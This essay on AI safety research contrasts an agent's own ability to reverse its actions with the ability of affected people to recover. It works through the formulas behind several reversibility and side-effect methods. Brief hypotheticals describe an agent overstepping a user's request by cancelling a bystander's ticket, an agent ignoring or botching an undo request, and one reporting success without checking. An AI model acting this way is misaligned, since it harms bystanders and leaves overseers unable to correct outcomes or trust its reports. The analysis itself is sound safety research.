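# Reversibility for an AI Agent and Recoverability for the People It Affects

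## Undoing a change: who can do it, and under what conditions

In AI safety research, an action is reversible if the world can afterwards return to the state it was in before, or close to it. The idea is mostly applied to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by acting on their surroundings, such as by driving a robot around a room or by editing files and sending messages through software tools. Some safety methods let an agent act only if it could return to its starting state, while others penalize it for actions that would prevent it from returning.

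Those methods usually measure what the agent could undo. The people affected may have less skill, access or time than the agent, and they may not know that anything happened. So whether an action counts as safe can depend on whose abilities the check measures.

### States, policies and the way back

Technical work on the subject describes the world as a collection of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, or of the part of it the model covers, such as where the robot stands, what each file contains, and who holds which password. An action moves the world from one state to another, and chance often affects which state comes next. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and a horizon is a limit on how long the policy runs.

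*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a paper on blocking risky actions by software agents, gives the definition of reversibility from classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. This holds even if the sequence is very long or nobody knows it, and the definition doesn't specify who would carry it out. According to *POLAR*, later work treats reversibility as a matter of degree.

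*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) addresses how a robot can learn by trial and error without wrecking itself. A Markov decision process is a model made up of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. Most learning methods of the time assumed a world in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", meaning that every state can be reached from every other. This is rarely true for physical machines; a robot helicopter that has crashed, for example, cannot recover on its own.

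One remedy starts from a home state, such as a helicopter sitting undamaged on the ground. The robot explores under one policy until someone recalls it, then switches to a return policy. Exploration counts as safe if the probability of getting home is at least the level the user chose beforehand.

That probability is a return probability. To state one properly, we have to specify who is returning to which earlier state, what policy they follow, and how much time they have. Moldovan and Abbeel specify that the robot is the one returning, but they set no deadline, and the recall only ends its exploration. For a person waiting for a lost record to be restored, the deadline may matter most.

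They also show that a way back can be useless if the robot doesn't know which way to take. Suppose the robot's information fits two maps equally well, and each map shows a different route home from some distant spot. A route home certainly exists, but going to that spot is still unsafe because the robot would have to guess which map is right. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that does well enough on average over everything the robot considers possible. Similarly, an old version of a document on a server doesn't help a clerk who doesn't know it is there.

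### Reversible for whom

The words "on its own" matter in the helicopter example, because a mechanic with spare parts may well get the machine flying again.

Scholars of environmental and social change also have trouble defining "irreversible". The legal scholar Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves only forward. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, worry about the opposite reading too, that nothing is irreversible because enough time, energy and resources could in principle undo any change's effects. Neither reading helps someone who has to make a decision.

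They resolve this by saying that a change is only ever irreversible *for* some party. This requires that the effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer, that the party neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them, and that the change destroys something the party has reason to regard as having no substitute. Creating something that has no equivalent, such as nuclear waste, can also count. A new law can be irreversible for a citizen but reversible for the government that passed it. When Tanzania's government gave foreign investors 99-year land leases, the country could expect to get the land back, but the smallholders who farmed it could not.

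Pols and Romijn also distinguish the party that starts a change from the party that bears it. AI agents make this distinction pressing, but it is easy to leave out. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 scientific articles that relied on these terms and found that about three quarters never defined them.

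Saying that a change can be undone is therefore incomplete without saying who would undo it, what that person or program knows, which tools and permissions they have, whose help they can get, how soon they must succeed, and how close to the original the result has to be. Whether the change can be undone may depend on any one of these. For example, an agent that overwrites a file but keeps a copy may be able to restore it in a second, while a colleague who discovers the damage after the copy has expired may have no way to repair it.

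*Agent reversibility* is the acting agent's ability to return the world to an earlier state, or close enough to it, using its own skills and access. *Human recoverability* is the ability of the people affected to correct or undo an outcome, given their own knowledge, time, skills and authority.

A change can be easy for the agent to reverse but hard for the people it affects to recover from, or the other way around. For example, if an office asks an agent to tidy up its records, the agent might convert them all into a format that it handles easily and the staff do not. The agent can convert everything back at any time, but the staff now struggle to read their own files, let alone correct them, so they have lost much of their ability to recover. No record is missing, and a check only of whether the agent could return to the old state would find nothing wrong.

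An agent may delete a file that it has no permission to restore, while an administrator can fetch it from a backup in a minute. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies software agents' actions by how far the agent could recover from them. For exact restoration, it requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without another person's intervention, and an assurance that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action that needs a human to repair it is put in a worse class. This makes sense for deciding when an agent should stop and ask, but it would be backwards as a guide to recoverability for the people affected, because there the hope is that a human can make the repair.

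### A cancelled ticket

The people affected by a change can include both the person who asked for it and others who didn't. Suppose a woman asks an agent to move her flight to a later day. The booking also covers her brother, and the agent cancels both tickets to rebook hers.

The woman is the user, the person the agent is assisting. Her brother is a bystander, someone whose situation the action changes but whom the agent is not assisting. An employee of the travel company who can instruct, correct or shut down the agent is an overseer. One person can fill more than one role, and the woman may well be an overseer too if she can stop the agent.

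The woman, the employee and the brother have very different chances of putting things right. The woman can look at the agent's messages and ask it to fix the mistake, and the employee can open the logs, but the brother may find out only at the airport. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes this kind of case, in which an operator can hold a complete technical trace of an action while the person affected has no notice, reference number or route to a correction. For every consequential action, Shi and DiFranzo want to know what can be undone, compensated for or repaired, "by whom, and within what time".

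Public documents seldom explain how people affected by an agent's action can have it undone. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 papers, manuals and other texts about agent systems. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of them. Only two clearly described a way to recover from an external effect. Only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action, and it was about contestable AI in general. A single coder did most of the classifying, the sample was chosen for its detail, and companies may have controls they do not write about. Still, far more texts showed effects on third parties than described how to recover from or challenge them, and bystanders are the people who depend most on a written procedure.

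Suppose someone then notices the mistake. If the airline gives the brother back his seat on the original flight at the original fare, that is restoration, which brings back the earlier state. If the flight has sold out, the airline can offer compensation, which makes up for a change that remains, such as a refund or a seat the next morning.

Computer scientists have long used compensation deliberately. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed long database jobs that held up other users' work. They split such a job into a series of smaller transactions and let other users' transactions run in between. If the job could not finish, the system ran compensating transactions to amend what the job had already done. These need not return the database to its state before the job began, which would be awkward once other people had been working in the meantime.

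Compensation always raises the question of who must find it acceptable. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable when a known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost, but the party doing the recovering decides what is acceptable. A refund to the sister's card might satisfy that test but do little for a brother who has missed a wedding. Pols and Romijn borrow the example of a loaf of bread, which may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water but is not a substitute for it.

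Restoring a file from a saved copy can erase work done after the copy was made. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the file from a copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four test files, this recovered the original text perfectly but erased the second writer's work. A more careful procedure removed only the agent's edit and kept the later work, but left the file alone where both edits fell on the same line. Colleagues may therefore strongly object to returning a file to its exact earlier state. If the agent has sent a message rather than edited a file, people who have read it will still know what it said, even if a saved copy is restored.

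How closely the restored state must match the original also depends on what people care about. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives the example of a robot that kicks a bucket of water into a pool. Refilling the bucket from the pool undoes the change if any water will do. It is a poor repair if the water had a carefully balanced salt content, and no repair at all if the water came from a late husband's last bath.

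### Why safety researchers took up reversibility

Reversibility is attractive because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should avoid. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, starts from the difficulty of specifying human preferences to a machine. A robot told to carry boxes across a room may knock over a vase on the way because nobody mentioned the vase. Krakovna calls this a side effect, a disruption that the task did not require. Breaking eggs is not a side effect if the task is to make an omelette. If the agent makes sure it can return to the starting state, it can also restore the unbroken vase and whatever else people turn out to care about in that state.

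In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna described work on side effects as a minimalist form of value alignment, the project of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Capturing everything people want may be very hard, but a general rule against large, unnecessary changes might be easier to state and might at least prevent catastrophes. She doubted, though, that such a rule could be useful without any information about human preferences. The examples discussed included Armstrong's bucket.

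A second argument concerns learning. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a principle that, in environmental and other policy, it makes sense to pay a premium to keep options open while new information comes in. With an AI agent, much of the missing information is about what people wanted. If someone can still undo the agent's mistake, people can see the result, object to it, and have it changed. People may learn the same thing from a permanent mistake, but too late to help in that case.

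This argument holds only if the people who learn of the mistake can do something about it, and agent reversibility does not guarantee that they can. An overseer can sometimes just tell the agent to put things back, but this works only if the overseer notices in time, the agent still has the access it had before, and it obeys. An overseer who distrusts the agent may also want to shut it down, which would prevent it from carrying out its return policy. In the office with the converted records, shutting down the agent could leave the staff with files that nobody there can convert back.

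This sort of obedience, which researchers call corrigibility, is separate from reversibility. People can correct a corrigible system or shut it down, and it does not manipulate them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a variant of corrigibility and proves that it implies, among other things, that people retain their autonomy. A high return probability for the agent does not imply this.

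Perhaps a safety check should instead track the goals people can still attain, their influence over what happens next, or their ability to notice what the agent is doing and stop it. The case for measuring only whether the agent can undo a change is mostly practical. Designers can often test what an agent can do, whereas people differ in what they know and how much time they have, and a bad model of them would introduce its own errors. But reversibility was meant to let people correct mistakes, and a measure that omits their abilities cannot show whether they still can.

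## How reversibility checks measure the agent's own ability to return

Between 2012 and 2021, researchers developed most of the methods for checking reversibility and tested them on simulated robots and in gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. The formulas are still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends one of them, and *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, cites much of the same work.

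The formulas seldom specify the party whose abilities they measure. That party is implicit in the policy that leads back to the earlier state and in the probabilities of what happens when the party acts.

### A guaranteed route home

In Moldovan and Abbeel's scheme, a robot explores until someone recalls it and then heads home. Their check needs a home state, a safety level δ such as 0.9, and the robot's belief about the terrain, which gives a probability to each way the unseen ground might turn out. An exploration policy passes if there is a return policy πᵣ for which

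E[ P(the robot reaches s₀ from S_T by following πᵣ) ] ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state, and S_T is the robot's state when it is recalled at time T. E is an average over the possible terrains and the places exploration might have taken the robot. The robot's abilities enter the formula through πᵣ, which the robot has to carry out, and through P, which depends on what happens when it tries.

Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The program instead finds the best return policy and, for every state, a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there. Then it picks the exploration policy that should uncover the most new ground while keeping the average of those bounds at δ or above. After each move, the robot updates its map and the program repeats both steps.

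Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. Their simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it permanently. They ran it for 15,000 steps and scored it by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell. A rover with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With δ at 0.98 the score was 7,680, at 0.90 it was 12,660, and at 0.70 it was 35,975. The rover learned more under even the strictest of these safety conditions than under none, and it learned more still when a lower δ allowed more risk.

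The 5-degree limit reflects the rover's abilities. Someone on foot could walk out of many of these craters, so the same check based on a walker's abilities would allow much more ground. The condition doesn't limit how long the return can take, but Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework could require a return within a fixed number of steps.

### Practising the way back

The rover's program has a model of what each move does. Often no such model exists, and the agent has to find out by trying. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. Someone usually has to reset everything before each attempt.

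Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had the agent learn to do this itself. It trains two policies in alternation. The forward policy earns reward for the task, and the reset policy earns reward for reaching states like those the agent started in. The reset policy comes with a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward it will collect after a given action in a given state. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that the reset will succeed. Before the agent carries out an action that the forward policy proposes, the program checks whether

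Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where s is the current state, a is the proposed action and Q_min is a threshold the designer sets. If the value is too low, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy then fails several times in a row, the program calls for a "hard" reset, which on a real robot means that a person comes and puts things right.

In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushes a puck, and can knock it out of reach, eventually earned the same reward as it did with standard training, but with half as many hard resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many.

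This formula measures the agent's skill, because Q_reset estimates what the agent's reset policy can do at its current stage of training. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that as the agent gets better at resetting, the set of states it may enter grows. This can happen without any change in the surroundings or the people in them. People appear only as the fallback, when a hard reset is needed, and the algorithm assumes that hard resets always work and are all equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that some are worse than others, since breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach, and they suggest giving each kind of reset its own cost.

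### Learning from the order of events

An agent can also estimate whether something can be undone without ever practising the undoing. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, begin with a definition. The degree of reversibility of action a in state s, within K steps, is

φ(s, a) = max over π of P(the agent visits s again within K steps, having taken a in s and then followed π)

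The maximum runs over the agent's own policies π, so the number describes how well the agent can return when it uses the best policy for doing so. This maximum is generally hard to compute, so the paper replaces it with a quantity that a program can learn from recordings.

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, but a ball bounces, so in a long recording "on the table" comes before "on the floor" only about half the time. The method samples pairs of moments from the agent's experience, shuffles each pair, and trains a neural network to restore the order, which requires no human labeling. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the method treats the step between the two moments as irreversible.

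Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent returns to the old state under its current policy is at most twice the share of cases in which the old state comes after the new one. A very low share therefore shows that this policy rarely returns, but a high share doesn't show that it often does, because the result sets only an upper limit on the probability.

The guarantee is much weaker for actions the agent could reverse if it tried. If every action has at least probability ρ of being chosen, a reversal that takes K steps guarantees a share of only ρ^K/2. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, undoing one push against a wall takes 17 actions. With ρ at 5%, the guaranteed share is below one in 10²², which is too small to be useful. In practice, the network did far better than the guarantee, identifying irreversible pushes in Sokoban with high accuracy.

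The program can use the estimate to penalize the agent for steps that look irreversible, which discourages them but still permits them if the reward is large enough. Or it can reject any action that looks too hard to reverse and draw another from the policy until one passes.

In Sokoban, only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but roughly half the levels cannot be solved without one. An agent trained with the penalty solved all 1,000 test levels, so the penalty did not stop it from making the necessary irreversible pushes. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the filter on the task of keeping a pole upright on a cart for up to 50,000 steps. They trained the estimator on recordings of random behaviour that lasted 20 steps on average. With a suitable threshold, an agent that chose at random among the actions the filter allowed kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps. Two standard learning agents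 kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

These are good results, but the recordings cover only what this agent happened to do. If it always visits one place before another, the network may classify the move as irreversible even though there is a way back that the agent never took. Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on the agent behaving in varied ways, and changing as it learns, to keep this error small.

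### Counting the states that remain in reach

An agent that has to break an egg to make an omelette can never return to its starting state. If it is penalized only for making that state unreachable, it receives the full penalty when it breaks the egg and no further penalty if it then sets fire to the kitchen.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, deal with this by looking at every state the agent could reach. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

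R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γ^N ]

where π is a policy of the agent, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y by following π, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. With γ at 0.9, a state one certain step away has reachability 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. If γ is exactly 1, time stops mattering and R is the best achievable probability of ever getting there.

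The relative reachability penalty is then

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. The current state is s. The baseline b is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, either since the start or only at its last step. The sum runs over every state x in S, and taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses of reachability count. The agent receives its task reward minus β·d, where β is a weight the designer chooses.

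Suppose an office agent looks after a single file, which can be in a shared folder, in an archive or deleted. The agent can move it between folder and archive in one step, and can delete it from either in one step. Nobody can bring back a deleted file. With γ at 0.9, the agent's reachabilities are:

| File is now | to shared folder | to archive | to deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the shared folder (baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
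| in the archive | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent archives the file, only the shared folder becomes harder to reach, and the penalty is (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. If it deletes the file, the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63.

The same sum can be done for a colleague who can delete files from the shared folder but has no access to the archive. While the file is in the shared folder, her reachabilities are 1, 0 and 0.9. Once it is in the archive, they are 0, 1 and 0, because she can do nothing with it there. Her penalty for the archiving is (1 + 0 + 0.9)/3, or 0.63, the same as the agent's penalty for deletion. Her penalty for archiving differs from the agent's only because π now ranges over the moves available to her.

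Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to a goal. The short route pushes the box irreversibly into a corner, while a slightly longer one pushes it aside. Even on the longer route, the agent can't restore the exact starting position, because after pushing the box back it stands on the wrong side of it. An agent penalized only for being unable to return to the baseline state therefore received the same penalty on both routes. It took the short one, scoring 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible. With relative reachability, it scored close to 1, averaged over 20 runs. But the exact formula compares all pairs of states, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

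*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later proposed rewarding the agent for how well it could carry out an unknown future task from the state it leaves behind. If the only possible future task is to return to the start, this is exactly a reward for reversibility. If every state is a possible goal, and the agent gets no credit for tasks that would have been impossible anyway, then in a world without chance the reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In every version, the agent itself carries out the future task.

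### Preserving what the agent could achieve

Reaching a state is only one kind of goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize the idea to any goal that a reward function can express. They call their method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which may be random. For each one, the agent learns a Q-value Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward of that kind it could collect in the long run if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

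PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the ordinary task reward, and R_AUP is the reward the agent actually learns from. SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra rewards, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Because of the vertical bars, the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, which affects whether the agent resists being switched off. Every Qᵢ depends on the agent's skill, because it is calculated as if the agent itself will pursue goal i.

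In the office file example, suppose the file starts in the shared folder and the agent has two extra goals. The first gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the file in the shared folder, and the second gives 1 for every step that begins with it in the archive. Future rewards shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the agent does nothing for a step, the two Q-values are 10 and 8.1, so SCALE is 18.1. If it archives the file, they become 9.1 and 9, and PENALTY is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If it deletes the file, they fall to 1 and 0, and PENALTY is 9 + 8.1 = 17.1. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, archiving reduces the agent's reward by about 0.07 and deletion reduces it by about 0.63. If either action would complete a task with a reward of 1, the agent archives the file.

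Measuring the agent's own abilities makes sense in the scenario Turner and colleagues describe. Designers give the agent a faulty reward function, see what goes wrong and correct it, and the same agent then carries out the corrected task. If it has smashed the factory's equipment by then, the correction comes too late. But the argument assumes that the agent remains available, and that whoever suffers from the mistake can get the designers to correct it.

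Turner and colleagues compared attainable utility preservation with relative reachability in five gridworlds, each designed to elicit one kind of mistake. Attainable utility preservation, using 30 randomly generated goals, got the best outcome in all five, and relative reachability did so in three. They expect relative reachability would also pass all five if its baseline were changed and it counted gains as well as losses, so those two design choices probably explain most of the difference.

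In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which living patterns grow and die. They used just one extra reward function, which a neural network generated from random exploration. In the hardest of four tasks, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another, it avoided only a quarter of them. The method calls for optimal Q-values but has to use learned ones, and side effects tended to rise when the extra reward functions were harder to learn. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also state that they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent", so the penalty does not depend on what people in that world could do.

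Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both depend on a sensible definition of doing nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) gives the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends this approach by replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ during operation to guarantee a limit on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. These scoring functions need not describe the agent's abilities and could in principle describe someone else's.

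### Whose rollback?

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, October 2025) trains an agent that keeps a running estimate Φ(s, a) of how often it has returned to state s within K steps of taking action a there. The agent learns from the reward r − λ(1 − Φ), which is lower for actions it rarely comes back from. When an action turns out much worse than the agent expected, a rollback returns the agent to the state it was in before the action.

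The study used two standard test worlds and ran each agent for 100,000 episodes. In one, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and if it falls, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. Falls decreased from 2.2 per episode to 0.004. In the other, a taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger, and it loses 10 points for each illegal pick-up or drop-off. These illegal actions decreased from 110 per episode to 0.07, while successful deliveries decreased from 99.4% to 98.5%.

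The simulator performs the rollback by setting the next state equal to the previous one, so the agent has not learned to undo anything. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes such an operation exists and that it can be hard to provide in real systems. The taxi agent used the rollback about 111 times per episode, almost exactly as often as the ordinary agent made an illegal move. This suggests that the taxi agent kept attempting illegal moves at about the same rate and the simulator reversed them before they counted.

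When Sorstkins and colleagues tested the components separately, rollback alone did slightly better than the full system in both worlds. The reversibility penalty alone did worse than ordinary learning, with 2.4 falls per episode instead of 2.2. They suspect the penalty treats harmless loops as hazards. These results support the value of an undo button, although in a real office it would matter who controls it. They hardly support the value of an agent that estimates what it can undo, but they come from two toy worlds and one simple estimator, so they don't refute the better results from Sokoban.

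### What a check for someone else would need

The return guarantee, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation can all be computed for another person using the same mathematics. They require a description of what that person can do, as in the example of the colleague and the archive. For files and accounts, access permissions already provide much of this description, so a rough version could be fairly easy to build. The return guarantee also requires the person's belief about the world in place of the robot's, and attainable utility preservation requires a set of goals. Random goals worked in the gridworlds, but it is unclear whether they would adequately represent what people want.

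But a person's permissions give only an upper limit on their ability to recover, because each of these formulas assumes that the party acts as well as possible. The colleague may be allowed to restore a file but not know where the menu is. Grinsztajn and colleagues also define reversibility for one fixed policy, without maximizing over policies, and this definition models real people better. Using it would require finding out how people behave when something has gone wrong.

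The learned methods cannot be applied to people without new data. The reset policy's Q-values come from the agent's own practice, and nobody will ask office staff to practise recovering from mistakes repeatedly so that a program can learn how often they succeed. The order-of-events method could run on logs of people's work, but people seldom undo things just to see whether they can. A check built on such logs would therefore err towards caution by treating many reversible actions as irreversible, while a check built on permissions would overestimate what people can reverse.

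An agent can also ask whether a state is irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier on labels that the agent requests as it learns. These labels concern the agent's own ability to return, but the agent could make the same request of the people affected, if they understand the situation well enough to answer.

The model still needs an assumption about what the agent does while the person tries to recover. The agent might help, stay out of the way, or carry on with its task and move the file again. The colleague's score above is based on the agent staying out of the way. If she can instead ask the agent to bring the file back, and it does, archiving causes her very little trouble.

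## How a check can pass when people cannot recover

The agent's return probability may differ greatly from people's own chances of recovery. Suppose the agent in the office described earlier has converted the staff's records into a format that it handles easily and they do not, and the staff must send the records to an auditor in the old format within five days.

On each day it tries, the agent restores the records with probability 0.99. The probability that it fails on all five days is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, so its return probability within the deadline is about 1. The conversion therefore passes any reversibility check based only on the agent.

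Now suppose the staff have to manage without the agent. With probability 0.6, they notice the conversion at once and have all five days to work on it. Otherwise, they find out only after the deadline. On each day they work on it, they succeed with probability 0.02. Their chance of recovery is

0.6 × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 0.06

If they can ask the agent to restore the records, and it complies with probability 0.9, they do much better:

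0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.54

Staff whose request fails can still try by themselves, but this adds only about half a percentage point.

These calculations treat each day as an independent attempt with the same chance of success, so they overestimate both parties' chances of recovery. Someone who has failed for three days probably lacks the right software and will fail on the fourth day too. An agent that fails on the first day may have lost something it needs, such as the original layout of the records, so one in ten billion is far too low an estimate of its chance of failure. But even if the agent's true return probability were 0.99, it would still pass a threshold of 0.95.

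### Knowledge, skill, time and permission

Removing one obstacle to recovery may achieve little while the others remain. If the agent announced every conversion, so that the staff always noticed, their chance of recovering on their own would rise only from 0.06 to 0.10. If training instead raised their daily chance of success from 0.02 to 0.3, their chance of recovering would be 0.50. With both changes, it would be 0.83.

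To recover, people may also need to know more than the fact that something has changed. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) discusses cases where an agent changes what people know or believe because its objective did not rule this out. One of its examples is changing someone's password, which leaves the account intact but its owner unable to get in.

They also ran an experiment in a simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal, puts everything away and leaves. A simulated person, who can't see inside closed cupboards, then comes in to fetch the dishes. A robot rewarded only for its own task put everything in the utensil cupboard, because that was faster. Each action took 1 point off its reward, and putting each item back where it came from would have taken off 4.

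If the person's policy was to try the other cupboard when the dishes were missing, the person scored 7 points lower because of the robot's choice. If the policy was to look in only one cupboard, the person never finished the task. The robot had not broken a dish or locked a door, and the person could physically open both cupboards. A reachability score for this person would therefore not reflect the failure if it assumed, as the usual formula does, that the person acts as well as possible. Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's policies by hand, so the experiment shows how this can happen but doesn't measure how often real people would give up.

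People who know everything that happened may still be unable to recover because they lack the skill. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes a robot that does research and tells a person all its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. The findings that only the robot understands directly increase only its own abilities. The office staff are in a similar position if the agent sends them a complete technical log of the conversion that none of them can read.

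The deadline matters much more for the staff than for the agent. If the staff had thirty days instead of five, and still noticed at once with probability 0.6, their chance of recovering alone would be 0.27. With no deadline, staff who kept trying would eventually succeed, so their return probability would be 1, the same as the agent's. A check without a deadline can therefore miss the problem even if it is computed for the right people. Adding a deadline to the agent's own check would not help here, since the agent easily meets it.

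The agent can also use up other people's time without doing anything permanent. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has finished using the tool. The agent could put the tool back at any moment, but until the shift ends, anyone else who needs it has to wait.

People without access cannot recover, however much skill or time they have. If the staff may read the records folder but not write to it, their daily chance of success is 0. In Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' simulated workshop, two agents each need to enter a factory, and there is only one key. When the first agent counted only its own reward, it left with the key, so the second agent could not finish its task and scored −123. If the first agent had returned the key on its way out, it would have lost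 1 point and the second agent would have scored −33.

People may also be technically able to reverse a change but lack the authority, for example because the records belong to another department. Or they may have the authority but no practical way to use it. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a customer shouldn't need access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected.

Even people who classify actions professionally may disagree about whose access counts. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft ratings of software tools with a second set, most of which Sufi produced by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of 148 ratings matched, partly because the two sets differed on who could perform the recovery.

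### What happens when the agent improves

Suppose the office used to have a weaker agent, which could restore converted records with probability 0.3 a day. Its return probability over five days was 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. This was below the threshold of 0.95, so the check stopped the agent from converting the records, and the staff kept files they could read.

Then the supplier improves the agent. Once the agent's daily chance of success exceeds about 0.45, its return probability rises above 0.95 and the check permits the conversion. The staff now have a conversion to undo, with no more skill, time or access than before.

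| | Weaker agent (0.3 a day) | Stronger agent (0.99 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's return probability in five days | 0.83 | about 1 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.95 | conversion blocked | conversion allowed |
| Staff's chance alone, if the conversion happens | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Staff's chance through a request to the agent, if the conversion happens | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The last row shows that a more capable agent is better for the staff if the conversion is going to happen anyway and the agent is cooperative. The harm comes from using the agent's skill to decide whether to allow the conversion.

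Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. On these figures, the stronger agent still passes at 0.99 or even 0.9999, while more of the weaker agents fail. An agent needs more skill to pass a stricter threshold, but the staff's skill still doesn't affect the decision.

The gap may also widen because people get worse at the task. Klassen and colleagues mention a concern from earlier work that people could lose know-how as they delegate more to machines. In the office, the employee who understood the old format may leave, and nobody may think it worth training a successor while the agent handles everything. The staff's daily chance could then fall below 0.02 without changing the agent's return probability.

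### Asking the agent to put things back

People can ask the agent to do the repair instead of doing it themselves. In the example, this raises the staff's chance of recovery from 0.06 to 0.54, and it may well be the easiest way to recover from everyday mistakes. It requires timely notice, continued access and obedience, and the agent must also understand which earlier state the staff want.

In Moldovan and Abbeel's scheme, a recall switches the robot to the return policy, so there is no doubt that it will try to return. An office agent reads a message and then decides what to do, so it might not try to restore the records even if its return probability is high. That probability only measures how likely it is to succeed if it tries.

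A request also cannot help people who don't know they need to make one. In the example, the staff still fail to recover with probability 0.46 when they can ask the agent, and not noticing in time accounts for 0.40 of that 0.46. If the agent told them about every conversion, their chance of recovering through a request would rise from 0.54 to 0.90. The same notice would help them much less if they had to do the work alone.

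If the staff shut down an agent they distrust, their chance of recovering falls back to 0.06 unless the office has an ordinary conversion program they can run themselves.

The agent may also be gone because the supplier has released a new version or the office has switched to another product. The return probability that justified the conversion applied only to the old agent. If its replacement can restore the records with probability 0.3 a day and is just as willing to help, the staff's chance of getting them back through a request is 0.45. If the replacement can't read the old agent's logs, it may be unable to help.

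Even when the original agent is still there, 0.9 may be too high for the cases that matter. People mostly ask for an undo after the agent has misjudged something, and whatever caused that mistake may also cause mistakes in the undo. An agent that wrongly believed the staff wanted a new format may restore the wrong version, or report success without checking. If it handled such requests correctly only half the time, the staff's chance of recovering with its help would be about 0.30.

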